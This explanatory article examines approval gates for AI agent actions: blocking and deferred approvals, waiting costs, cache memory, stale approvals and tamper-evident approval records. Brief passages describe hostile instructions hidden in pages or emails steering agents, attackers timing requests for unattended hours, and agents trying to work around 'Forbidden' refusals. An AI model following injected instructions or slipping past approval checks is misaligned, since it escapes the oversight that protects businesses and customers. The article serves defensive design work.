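# Blocking and deferred approvals for AI agent actions: waiting costs, queues and why people bypass them

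## What an approval gate does and the ways an action can wait

An approval gate holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person or an automatic check allows or refuses it. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on real systems, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Companies gate some of these actions because a model can misread an instruction, or follow a hostile one hidden in a web page or an email, and a payment or a deletion can be hard to undo.

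The model produces only text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model, as a loop that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it (tool calls), sends back the results and starts again. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and the gate sits between the request and the decision.

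An online retailer might run three agents. A support agent emails customers and issues refunds. A coding agent writes changes to the shop's software and merges them into the version everyone uses. A data agent corrects and deletes records in the customer database. Much of this work is harmless. In a support workflow in *Agentao* (2026), the agent looks up the customer, searches the help articles and drafts an answer, and may need approval only to send it. Larger systems can have similar proportions. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a work-order system that offers its agents 85 tools, of which 45 only read data and 20 require approval.

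### One refund, from proposal to record

Suppose the support agent wants to refund $400, and the retailer requires a person to agree to anything above $200. The proposal has to be exact enough to judge. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that intercepts agents' actions, writes an action as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

where t is the tool (here the payment system), op the operation (refund), p the parameters (amount and card), id the identities behind the request, ctx everything that has happened in the session so far, and ts the time. The context matters because harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. A policy may let an agent read customers' private data and also let it email outsiders, and an agent that does one right after the other may be leaking the data.

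Next, the policy check in Pan and Hou's system verifies that the request is well formed, that the agent's role may use the tool, and that the agent may access this particular record. The system then scores the risk, starting from the tool's base score of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). It adds 1 for each aggravating circumstance, such as more than ten affected records, a batch of more than five items, or an action that can't be undone. It subtracts 1 if the action affects a single record, and another 1 if it stays within the user's own store. The total is limited to between 0 and 3, and any action that scores 2 or more goes to a person.

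If the retailer rated refunds as medium, a single irreversible refund would score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and go through without approval. A batch of twenty would reach 4, which the system caps at 3, and would stop at the gate. None of Pan and Hou's factors is an amount of money, so a $4 refund and a $40,000 one would score the same, and the retailer would have to add its $200 rule separately.

Companies disagree about what should do the scoring. Amazon Web Services recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that fixed rules make the final decision, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent can be fooled by the same trick. Anthropic uses a model for this job in its coding agent, Claude Code, but limits what the model sees. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model sees only the user's messages and the agent's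 bare tool calls, not the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain hostile instructions.

The decision can be yes, no or "wait", and a yes does not yet move any money. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed contract between agents and the systems that govern them, separates approving an action from sending it. After a yes, the governing system records a permission to send that exact request at most once. Immediately before sending, it checks that the approval still holds and then uses up the permission for good.

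HGC's precautions address two ordinary accidents. The agent may change the amount after the manager has agreed, so the old approval no longer covers the request. Or the connection may drop after the request has gone out, so nobody knows whether the customer has the money, and a retry could pay twice. Majid has the system record that outcome as unknown rather than failed, and hold back conflicting work until evidence shows whether the payment went through. These accidents are real, but HGC is still only a design, with no implementation or measurements.

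The gate's last step is to record the decision. AWS advises companies to log who reviewed the request, when the notice went out, when the answer came back, what the operation was and what the reviewer decided. An auditor who sees only "approved" in such a log can't tell what was approved or whether a person approved it, because the meaning varies by product. Majid compared the documentation of several products and found that an approval covers a single tool call in DeepSeek Harness but can cover a whole category of commands for a session in OpenAI's Codex. In Amazon's AgentCore, an automatic policy grants permission without a person's approval.

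### Must the action wait, and must the agent wait?

People often treat these two questions as one, which seems to cause most of the confusion about approvals. Treating them separately gives four arrangements.

Under **blocking approval**, the action waits and the agent does nothing else until the answer comes. The retailer uses it when the data agent asks to delete 3,000 customer records that look like duplicates, since everything the agent would do next depends on whether those records still exist. Joshi knew how five harnesses handle an unanswered request, and four of them wait without any limit. A harness can instead refuse the request after a set time, which makes the decision for the person, or keep waiting and send a reminder. A variant, the suspended run, saves the agent's state and frees the computer during the wait.

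**Deferred approval** parks the action in a queue while the agent goes on with other work. The $400 refund fits here. The support agent receives a reference number for the pending request and turns to the next customer's ticket, and the answer reaches it later. This is how Pan and Hou's system handles approvals, so that one risky operation cannot freeze a whole session. The difficulty is to know which other work is safe to continue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for software that traces which planned actions depend on the held one and carries on with the rest. Errico's specification has a similar rule: an action that needs the held action's result must wait too, and independent actions should proceed. (Errico uses "defer" in a narrower sense, for an action that the system holds because it lacks the information to judge it. An action that waits for a person is a "step-up".)

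In **deny-and-continue**, Anthropic's term, an automatic check refuses the action and the agent looks for another way. Suppose the retailer's coding agent tries to push a change straight into the main version of the software. The check returns a refusal as the result of the tool call. The agent opens a pull request instead, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it. In Claude Code's auto mode, simple rules allow the agent to read files and edit within the project, so most actions never reach the checking model. If that model refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

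Joshi recommends outright refusal for a different reason. If a timer starts an agent at night when nobody is there to approve its actions, a request would wait forever, so the harness should refuse the action immediately and return the reason to the agent.

**After-the-fact review** lets the action run immediately and has someone check it later. The retailer handles routine emails like this, and a supervisor reads a sample every Friday. Software developers already do much of their checking this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists "post-hoc review", in which developers verify and correct an agent's output after it has finished, as one of four kinds of oversight work. A reviewer who rejects an action at this stage can only try to undo it, which is sometimes impossible. Errico gives sent emails and financial transfers as examples of irreversible effects. The retailer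 should reserve this arrangement for messages where a mistake would require an apology at worst.

| Arrangement | Does the action wait? | Does the agent wait? | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | Yes | Yes | Deleting 3,000 customer records |
| Deferred approval | Yes | No | Refunding $400 |
| Deny-and-continue | No, the check refuses it | No | Pushing code straight into the main version |
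| After-the-fact review | No, it runs at once | No | Sending a routine email |

Deny-and-continue and after-the-fact review get the same two answers, but their risks are nearly opposite, because the doubtful action never happens under the first and always happens under the second.

### Three meanings of "asynchronous"

Product pages and papers describe many of these arrangements as "asynchronous", and the word covers three different things.

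Sometimes the software halts the run and saves its state while an action waits for approval. AWS recommends its Step Functions service for "asynchronous workflows" with separate reviewers. The workflow issues a token, pauses, and resumes when an approval application returns the token with an answer. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an approval step that can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running. The reviewer can answer when convenient, but the task makes no progress until then.

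In other systems, the agent keeps working while the action waits. This takes some engineering, because a common interface for language models requires a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a workaround for slow tools, in which the harness returns an interim response saying the call is still running, then delivers the real result when it arrives. A tool call waiting for a manager's approval can work the same way. The AWS page describes this kind of waiting as well as the other, under the name "asynchronous processing", in which an agent acknowledges a request and the approval continues in the background.

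In research on human oversight, "asynchronous" can mean that the action has already happened. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines asynchronous oversight as periodic review of what a system has done, for instance in logs or audits. In its study, tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on the AI's answers, which the students had already received.

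A retailer that buys "asynchronous approval" could therefore get a system that holds each refund until someone approves it, or one that issues every refund and has someone review the list afterwards. It would do better to ask the vendor the two questions in the table.

### What the person sees and what they can answer

The best overview of current practice is a survey by Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent is running. They used public material, so they may have missed mechanisms that companies do not disclose.

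Most of the 15 systems ask the person to approve a single command or tool call. Some show a file change as a comparison of old and new text. Others, such as Google's Gemini CLI, ask for broader permission when the agent reaches the limits of what it is allowed to do. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code. Wang and colleagues found batch approval, where one answer covers several related actions, only in IsolateGPT, a research design.

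Approving larger units of work means fewer interruptions, but it hides more detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. For example, "Refund everyone we charged twice on Tuesday" is a good plan, but it doesn't show that the agent has the wrong card for one of the customers. Small units can give the reviewer very little information, since the typical prompt in the survey is one raw command on one line. Joshi would at least have the harness show its own warning above the agent's description, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command.

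Systems also differ in when they ask for approval. Some ask before every action. Others ask only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when a risk estimate passes a threshold, or when the command would leave its sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. Microsoft's Agent Framework can also bring in a person when the agent's confidence is low.

The simplest prompts accept yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action before it runs, so a manager could cut the $400 refund to $250 without sending the agent back. Devin accepts comments along with the answer. The most common design in the survey adds an "always allow" button, which also lets the agent take future actions that nobody has proposed yet without asking. AWS accepts such standing permissions for routine work if each one names a specific command, resource or shape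 of parameters, and advises against any that cover a whole type of operation. Under this advice, the retailer could always allow refunds of up to $20 to the original card, but not all refunds.

The survey by Wang and colleagues is already out of date in one respect, because it lists Claude Code as a system that asks before every action by default. The survey also observes that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. One reason, given in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests. For these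 users, the default has changed from blocking approval to deny-and-continue, with a person as the fallback. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

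## Blocking approvals: how they work and what the wait costs

When the retailer's data agent asks to delete the 3,000 apparent duplicates, the harness pauses the loop before carrying out the tool call and shows the request to a person, ideally with the exact command and a sample of the records. It doesn't call the model while it waits. If the person agrees, the harness deletes the records and sends the result back to the model. If the person refuses, the harness sends back the refusal as the result. The loop then resumes where it stopped.

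Unless the harness adds the time to the text the model reads, a result that arrives after two days looks the same as one that arrives after two seconds.

Iddio's *The Case for Blocking HTTP Approvals* (2026) describes about the simplest way to block an agent's action until a person approves it. Iddio makes a proxy, a program that passes requests from an agent to the controls of a company's servers. When a request needs approval, the proxy shows a prompt on the user's screen and keeps the agent's network connection open. Once the user clicks "Approve", the proxy forwards the request to the server and returns the response over the same connection, so the agent's software cannot distinguish the wait from a slow server.

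In the textbook design, which has more parts, the proxy refuses the request and returns a token. The agent's software uses the token to check periodically for an answer, then resubmits the request once someone has approved it. Iddio doesn't control the programs that agents use, so it rejected this design. An ordinary command-line tool can't handle approval tokens and only reports a "Forbidden" error, which leads the agent to try to fix permissions that aren't broken.

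### Saving the run to storage

Holding a connection open works for half a minute but is a poor way to wait overnight. Iddio also keeps its list of pending approvals only in working memory, so a restart would presumably lose them. Suspending the run avoids both problems. The harness writes the conversation so far, the pending tool call and the agent's place in the task to storage, along with an identifier for matching the answer to the request, then shuts the process down. When the answer arrives, the harness loads the saved state, perhaps on a different machine, and resumes the run. Choi and Joshi (2026) point out in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* that toolkits for building agents already offer approval as a built-in "interrupt".

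The saved state doesn't cover everything the agent was relying on. Login sessions expire, and temporary files may be gone. The shop also stays open, so by Monday a customer may have placed an order under one of the 3,000 "duplicates" that a manager looked at on Friday. The manager's yes is then a stale approval, given before circumstances changed. The last-moment check in Majid's HGC design is meant for such cases. For the data agent, it would mean at least recounting the records and looking for new orders.

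### When nobody answers

A blocking approval needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes. Iddio's proxy refuses the request after 30 seconds. Most of the harnesses in Joshi's comparison wait without a limit, which is safe for the data but can leave a run hanging for days because a notification went to someone on holiday.

If there is a time limit, silence should normally count as a refusal. A reviewer who hasn't replied may have no objection, but may also be away or not have seen the request. If the harness wrongly refuses the deletion, the agent can ask again tomorrow, but if it wrongly allows the deletion, the retailer may lose customers' order histories. Treating silence as approval would also make the gate weakest at night and on holidays, and an attacker who had planted an instruction in something the agent reads could time the request for those hours.

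There are exceptions when the delay itself causes harm. If an agent finds a web page exposing customers' home addresses and asks to take it down, the request should not lapse just because the manager is asleep. The retailer can anticipate such cases and allow them in a written rule, which is better than having a timer approve whatever is pending.

The length of the limit matters too. If answers take 15 minutes on average and the waits follow an exponential distribution, only about 3% of answers would arrive within 30 seconds. That distribution is the standard model for waits in which the time already spent doesn't help predict the time left. Iddio's limit makes sense for the situation it was built for, where a developer is sitting at the machine running the agent. If the approver were a manager with other work to do, nearly every request would be refused.

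A harness should also tell the agent why a request failed, because the agent should respond differently to "nobody answered" than to "no". Iddio logs timeouts separately, but the agent gets the same kind of "Forbidden" response that, according to Iddio, led agents to try to repair permissions. Iddio expects the agent to retry, and each retry creates a new prompt, so a person who steps away for ten minutes could miss the same question twenty times.

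### The run-time formula

For a run with blocking approvals, the elapsed time is

total time = working time + number of gated actions × mean wait

Say the data agent's clean-up takes 2 hours of work and includes 6 deletions that need approval, and the manager takes 15 minutes on average to answer each request. The run takes 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5 hours. The agent is idle for 1.5 of those hours, or 43% of the time.

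Small changes to the example move the result a good deal:

| Case | Total time | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of work, 6 gates, 15 minutes each | 3.5 hours | 43% |
| Half as many gates | 2.75 hours | 27% |
| Answers in 5 minutes | 2.5 hours | 20% |
| An agent that works twice as fast | 2.5 hours | 60% |
| One of the 6 requests sits from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 18.25 hours | 89% |

Doubling the agent's speed saves an hour but raises the idle share to 60%, because the person takes just as long to answer. As models get faster, waiting for approvals will take up a growing share of the run even if the approval process stays the same.

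The overnight case shows how much a few long waits can raise the mean. Choi and Joshi use 30 minutes as their reference wait because people answer email within tens of minutes and human review of agents' code can take hours. In one of their test workloads, the mean wait is 30 minutes, but half the requests wait an average of 1 minute and the other half an average of 59. A manager who remembers mostly the quick answers will underestimate how much delay the gate causes.

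The formula uses a fixed mean wait, but the wait grows when many requests are queued for the same reviewer. It also leaves out the rework that follows a refusal or a yes with comments, which can take longer than the wait. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app and two AI reviewers checked each one. The agents waited 47 minutes in total for the reviews and spent 289 minutes on the fixes. The reviews found 127 problems, of which about 36 were real bugs, so much of that rework was worth having.

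### Who pays for the wait

The most obvious effect of waiting for approval is a late result, and how much that matters depends on who needs it. Probably nobody notices if the clean-up finishes at 3.30 instead of 2, but all 40 customers waiting for replies notice if the support agent stops for 90 minutes.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) estimates that a question that requires the reviewer to check three browser tabs takes ten minutes, while one that comes with options and a recommendation takes ten seconds. These are guesses, and Fortin's company sells an approval tool, but the gap between them is believable. At those rates, the data agent's six requests would take the manager either an hour or a minute. Fortin also cites IBM researchers who interviewed developers and found that streams of permission requests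 wore them out, on top of the effort of switching between tasks.

Interruptions are worse when every request looks equally urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights a remark by an Anthropic engineer, who compared agents to children who demand help with a juice box as loudly as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects the remark to an older finding about automation, that a machine can't choose a good moment to interrupt if it doesn't have a model of what a person is busy with.

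A reviewer can protect their time by answering in batches, but under blocking approval the agents have to wait for the next batch. Fortin mentions a developer who reads all blocked prompts from 8:00 to 8:30 each morning. An agent with six gates in a row would stop at the first, get its answer the next morning, soon reach the second and stop again, so the two-hour clean-up could take most of a week.

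An idle agent costs less than an idle employee because the harness isn't calling the model, so it uses no tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The agent may still tie up a process or a test environment, or hold a lock on a file that a colleague needs. Such a lock would be a good reason to suspend the run properly instead of leaving it waiting.

### What a waiting model keeps in memory

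The remaining burden of waiting falls on whoever runs the model, and it is the only one that researchers have measured carefully. As a language model reads text, it computes a set of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and reuses them for each new token it writes. These numbers are stored in the key-value (KV) cache, which takes 327,680 bytes per token in Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Choi and Joshi tested.

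The test used 2,161 recorded conversations between agents and simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Each was cut off just before the agent's first change to the database, where the rules require the customer's consent. The median conversation held 8,400 tokens, which took up about 2.75 gigabytes of cache. About 5,400 of those tokens were instructions shared by all the conversations, leaving 3,000 tokens, or about 1 gigabyte, specific to the customer.

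During the wait, the operator can keep that gigabyte in the fast memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, move it to the server's ordinary memory, or throw it away and have the model read the conversation again later. Choi and Joshi put the options on one scale, the GPU time each takes away from other requests. If a request waits ℓ seconds, option j costs

C_j(ℓ) = α_j ℓ + β_j

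where α_j is the cost of each second of holding and β_j the one-time cost of resuming. On their server of four H100 GPUs, the figures for a 15-minute wait work out as follows.

| Option | Holding cost (GPU-seconds per second) | Resuming cost (GPU-seconds) | Cost of a 15-minute wait (GPU-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in GPU memory | 0.0176 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Move to ordinary memory | 0 while there is room | 0.02 | 0.02 |
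| Discard and recompute | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Moving the cache uses fewer resources than keeping it once the wait exceeds about one second, and discarding it also uses fewer than keeping it after just under two minutes. People rarely answer within a second, so Choi and Joshi move the cache out as soon as the request stops.

Choi and Joshi also measured the effect of keeping all caches in GPU memory. With 72 suspended conversations filling about 89% of the cache space, the server completed 41% fewer requests from active users. A suspended conversation resumed in about 70 milliseconds instead of 700, a difference nobody would notice after a 15-minute wait. The 41% drop is a reason not to hold caches in GPU memory, but it doesn't show what operators lose to approvals today. Choi and Joshi had to modify vLLM, the widely used program they ran the model on, because it normally discards idle caches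 when memory runs short.

Ordinary memory fills up too. By Little's law, the number of conversations waiting at any time equals their arrival rate multiplied by the mean wait. In one of Choi and Joshi's simulations, the server's ordinary memory had room for 425 suspended conversations, enough for about 14 new ones a minute with 30-minute waits. Above that critical rate, their controller can put a time limit on each stored cache. The limit gets shorter as the load rises, and is about 30 minutes at twice the critical rate.

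Whether a time limit helps depends on the pattern of waits. If some people answer in a minute and others in an hour, a request that has already waited half an hour probably belongs to a slow reviewer, and its cache space is better used for another request. If waits are exponentially distributed, the time already spent doesn't help predict the time remaining, and the limit only discards caches that the model will soon need. The controller therefore tests a sample of past waits with and without the limit and keeps whichever rule performs better.

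At twice the critical load, the controller completed 23–51% more active requests than vLLM, depending on the pattern of waits and whether vLLM could also use ordinary memory. Giving vLLM 380 gigabytes of ordinary memory barely increased the number of caches that survived, because vLLM first removes the cache that has gone unused the longest, which nearly always belongs to a conversation waiting for a person. The waits in these tests were artificial, and a language model played the customers who gave or refused consent. Choi and Joshi had no data on how often real services reach the critical load.

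Memory use matters little for the retailer. Even the wasteful option uses 15.8 GPU-seconds for a 15-minute wait, less than half a percent of one GPU-hour. The results matter to companies that serve thousands of agents at once. They also suggest that suspended runs can restart quickly, because rereading a whole conversation from scratch, including the shared instructions, took about 1.4 seconds.

### Do agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people?

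The most quoted figure on waiting is that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Fortune). It comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study also found that by August 2026 the agents in these sessions, which employees steered directly, were working six hours for every hour their people worked. It combined personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' scorecards with 17 staff interviews (summarized in Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*).

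Approvals almost certainly don't cause all of the 80%, so the wait for them should be shorter than the four hours per hour of work that the run-time formula would otherwise imply. "Human input" also covers new instructions, confirmation of results and decisions about what to do next, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. No approval setting would remove the wait in Fortin's example, where an agent stops to ask whether "the customer" means the account owner or the person who filed the ticket. Anthropic had also said in August that auto mode, which removes most permission prompts, was already the default for all Claude Code use inside the company. Approvals of single actions may therefore be a small part of the 80%.

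Nights could account for a large part of the waiting time. The study's count of agents' working hours leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes (Park, 2026, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary). If the 80% figure has no such cutoff, a session left open from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. after one hour of work counts as 94% waiting, even though nobody was slow to answer. Anthropic released totals and charts but not the raw data, so outsiders can't separate waits for approval from waits for answers to questions or overnight gaps.

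Even without nights or approval gates, an agent may be idle 80% of the time in an ordinary conversation. Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before handing back to the user, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the user then takes three minutes to read the result and type the next instruction, the agent is idle for 80% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the 45-second figure comes from an earlier study of Claude Code users and a median doesn't reflect the long runs.

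Hochstein's more fundamental objection is that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Someone who steers five sessions in turn will leave most of them waiting most of the time, but may still get far more done than with one session that never stops. The study also suggests that faster approvals would not remove the bottleneck, which is human attention. It estimates that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week just to read what their agents write, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

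No person took part in Blahunka's night of app-building, so none of the time went to waiting for human approval. An AI manager approved the plans and AI reviewers checked the code, yet the model was working only 26% of the time. Tests and checks on a simulated phone took about two thirds of the night. This is one developer's log and may not be typical, but a company that wants faster agents should time its own runs before it blames the approvals.

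### Do people ship more without approval prompts?

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. That figure is plausible. If the whole gain came from removing the prompts, approvals must previously have taken 20% of the elapsed time, the same share the data agent would lose to six five-minute gates.

The figure is hard to interpret because the people or companies using auto mode had chosen it. Anthropic published the figure a week before auto mode became the default for anyone. These users may already have been the heaviest users, or teams with good automated tests, who had less to fear from an unattended agent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for these differences.

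The workforce study makes a better comparison. Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who took up coding agents and 74 who hadn't yet, and compared each person's output before and after, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose after adoption. This design removes fixed differences between people, such as talent, but it can't rule out that engineers took up agents just as a busy project began. The researchers warn that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026) and that more code isn't necessarily better code. They also measured the effect of having coding agents at all, so their result doesn't support the 25% figure for auto mode. A company with enough teams could measure auto mode's effect by switching it on for half of them at random. Until someone does that, the 25% is best read as a difference between two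 groups of customers, an unknown part of which is due to the missing prompts.

### The case for blocking

With blocking approval, the agent changes nothing while it waits, so the manager deciding on the 3,000 records judges the database more or less as it stands. This advantage shrinks as the wait gets longer, because other staff and agents may change the database in the meantime.

Blocking also keeps the agent from building on a step that hasn't been approved. Suppose the agent had assumed the deletion would go through, and had merged order histories and recalculated loyalty points for the remaining customers. If the deletion were then refused, the retailer would have to find and reverse all of that work. With blocking approval, the retailer would lose only the time spent waiting.

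The software is also simpler, so there is less to get wrong. Iddio's proxy works with unmodified standard tools and has no tokens to lose or queue to reconcile. Some of that simplicity comes from the 30-second limit. Iddio admits that hanging connections use up memory and that the proxy has no rate limit, so an agent stuck in a loop could flood it with requests. A suspended run needs more machinery but still has only one thread of work to track.

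Blocking delays work least when a run has few gates and the reviewer is close at hand. Otherwise, the wait gives people a reason to bypass the gate. Blocking also adds no delay compared with deferring when all the remaining work depends on the answer, as it does for the data agent. The support agent has other tickets it could work on while a refund is pending, and blocking would hold those up.

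## Deferred approvals: how they work and where they fail

Deferring approval of the $400 refund lets the support agent help other customers, but it creates new risks because the agent keeps working and the shop keeps trading while the request waits.

### The life of a parked refund

The agent proposes the refund at 10:00. In the work-order system that Pan and Hou describe, the software saves a snapshot of the request with the tool's name, the parameters, the risk assessment and the exact records involved. Agents in this system can write "downtown branch" instead of an ID number, and the software finds the matching record. If the snapshot kept only the phrase, the phrase might match a different branch by the time somebody approved the request. AWS recommends also saving what the reviewer will need, such as the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, before notifying them.

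The agent gets an estimate of the wait along with the reference number for the pending request. It can tell the customer that the refund is under review, or work out what to offer if the manager says no, before it turns to other tickets. Google's *Function tools*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes "long running functions" that free an agent for other tasks in the same way.

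The request then has to reach a person. Auth0, which sells login software, recommends a standard called CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication) in *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*. The agent sends its request to an authorization server, which notifies the person by phone, email or text message and returns the answer to the agent. The waiting has to happen in the background. In Amazon's AgentCore, code that stops to wait for a reviewer can block replies to the service's health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a response.

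When the manager decides, Pan and Hou's system sends the agent a message, which the agent takes into account the next time it plans. A refusal includes the manager's reason, so the agent can explain it to the customer.

An unanswered request should normally lapse, as under blocking approval, but AWS suggests trying a second reviewer first. If someone stops the agent while a request is still open, Joshi's design withdraws every open request, so a manager who taps "approve" an hour later gets a refusal instead of releasing money for a run that has ended.

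Once a manager approves an action, Pan and Hou's system restores the snapshot and resumes exactly where it stopped, which guarantees that the parameters are the ones the manager saw. But that point comes after the permission and risk checks, so the system relies on results that may be hours old. *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, sends the original action through all the checks again, in case the agent has lost its permissions in the meantime. The resubmitted action has one marker that keeps the approval rule from holding it again and another that keeps the system from reserving its cost twice.

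The software must also avoid paying twice. Pan and Hou's system computes a key from chosen fields of each request. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the system returns the first result instead of repeating the action. If the key contains only the customer and the amount, the system mistakes a second legitimate $400 refund on the same day for a duplicate. A retry after the weekend still gets through, because the 24 hours have passed.

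In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tested a similar safeguard by sending a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. Real duplicates can be harder to spot. Majid points out that a replacement agent might describe the same transaction under a new key, and the customer would get the money again.

### Approved two hours too late

At 11:15 the customer, tired of waiting, phones the shop, and a colleague refunds the $400 by hand. At noon the manager approves the deferred refund, and the customer receives the money twice. The snapshot ensured that the amount, card and customer were the ones the manager saw, but it couldn't prevent changes outside the request, such as the colleague's refund.

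Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, a problem much older than AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a version in which an agent validates something outside itself, such as a file or a web page, then acts on its old copy after the original has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark for this fault in AI agents, with 66 tasks. They cut the fault rate from 12% to 8% by rewriting prompts, monitoring files and other data for changes, and combining the check and the use into one tool call. The gap they studied can be as short as the time between two tool calls, but a deferred approval can stretch it to hours.

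How quickly an approval goes stale depends on what it is about. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) used five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and an online marketplace that repairs its own software. They judged each proposed action, then judged the same action again eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals that were correct when given had become wrong by then. Steps differ in length between systems, and automatic rules did the judging, so an organization can't use these percentages to predict its own rate of stale approvals.

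A faster reviewer would help in the marketplace but do little for the sensor network. In the marketplace, the share of verdicts that had changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already close to 48% after one step and then barely moved.

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

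lifetime = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent rate of change

Suppose the retailer approves a half-price offer on condition that at least 20 units remain in stock. There are 50 units now, and stock has been falling by about 10 an hour, so the approval lasts (50 − 20) ÷ 10 = 3 hours. In the simulations, this rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. It could still fail if orders suddenly surged, because it assumes that stock will keep falling at its recent rate.

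Many approvals have no such number to watch. Approval for the refund stays valid until someone else pays it, with no warning beforehand. For these approvals, the software has to check that the action is still valid just before it acts.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested what a second check after approval has to include. Of 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 became invalid after approval because a simulated change had altered the action or its circumstances. A system that checked only at approval time necessarily carried out all 4,403. Rechecking only whether the action was the same let through 61% of them, and rechecking only permissions and related conditions let through 39%. Rechecking everything let through none and blocked none of the 5,899 actions that were still valid.

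Shu then tested the full check on a suite that other researchers had written, and 25% of the suite's 2,560 attacks got through. Many of the attacks in the suite depended on facts that the check didn't cover, such as where a piece of data had come from, and a recheck protects only against the changes that its designer thought to list.

For the refund, the recheck should include whether anyone has already refunded the order, whether the customer has disputed the charge with the bank, and whether the manager still has the authority to approve it. For Auth0's example of a stock purchase that the user can approve "whenever you have a moment", it should include the price.

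A valid approval can still lead to a result that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule also adds a notification. The paper's program, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the application approved. If the two differ, it reverses the whole change. In a test on 206 public business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every faulty one. This works best when the database can hold a change open for inspection. A payment request to an outside bank may take effect before anyone can inspect the result.

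### Guarded Commits: tying the approval to the action

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) has one of the most complete designs for connecting an approval to the action it allows. In its main example, software merges a coding agent's pull request once a reviewer has approved it. The design makes the approval a record that the software must check before it can merge anything, rather than a line in a log. The paper treats approval as a blocking step, but the same check would work for a parked action.

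The software first saves a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer will see. For a pull request, that includes the changed lines, the test results, the findings of automatic code checks and the project's rules. It stores this copy under a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content, so any later change to the content would produce a different hash. It also records the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, the version of the rules and the version of the program that displayed the evidence. An auditor can then reconstruct what the reviewer saw, except for anything she looked at elsewhere, such as a chat with a colleague. The software records the decision in a ledger that it can add to but not rewrite.

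Just before the merge, a small program called the adapter checks four conditions:

1. The run passed through the approval step that its plan requires. If the plan has branches, an approval on one branch doesn't count for another.
2. The decision used the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the software fixed at the start of the run.
3. The change has the fingerprint that the reviewer approved. If she edited it, the record contains fingerprints of the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter will merge only the result.
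4. If the software reused an old decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking, the conditions for doing so hold.

If any condition fails, the adapter refuses to merge, and the workflow goes back for a new decision or a corrected plan.

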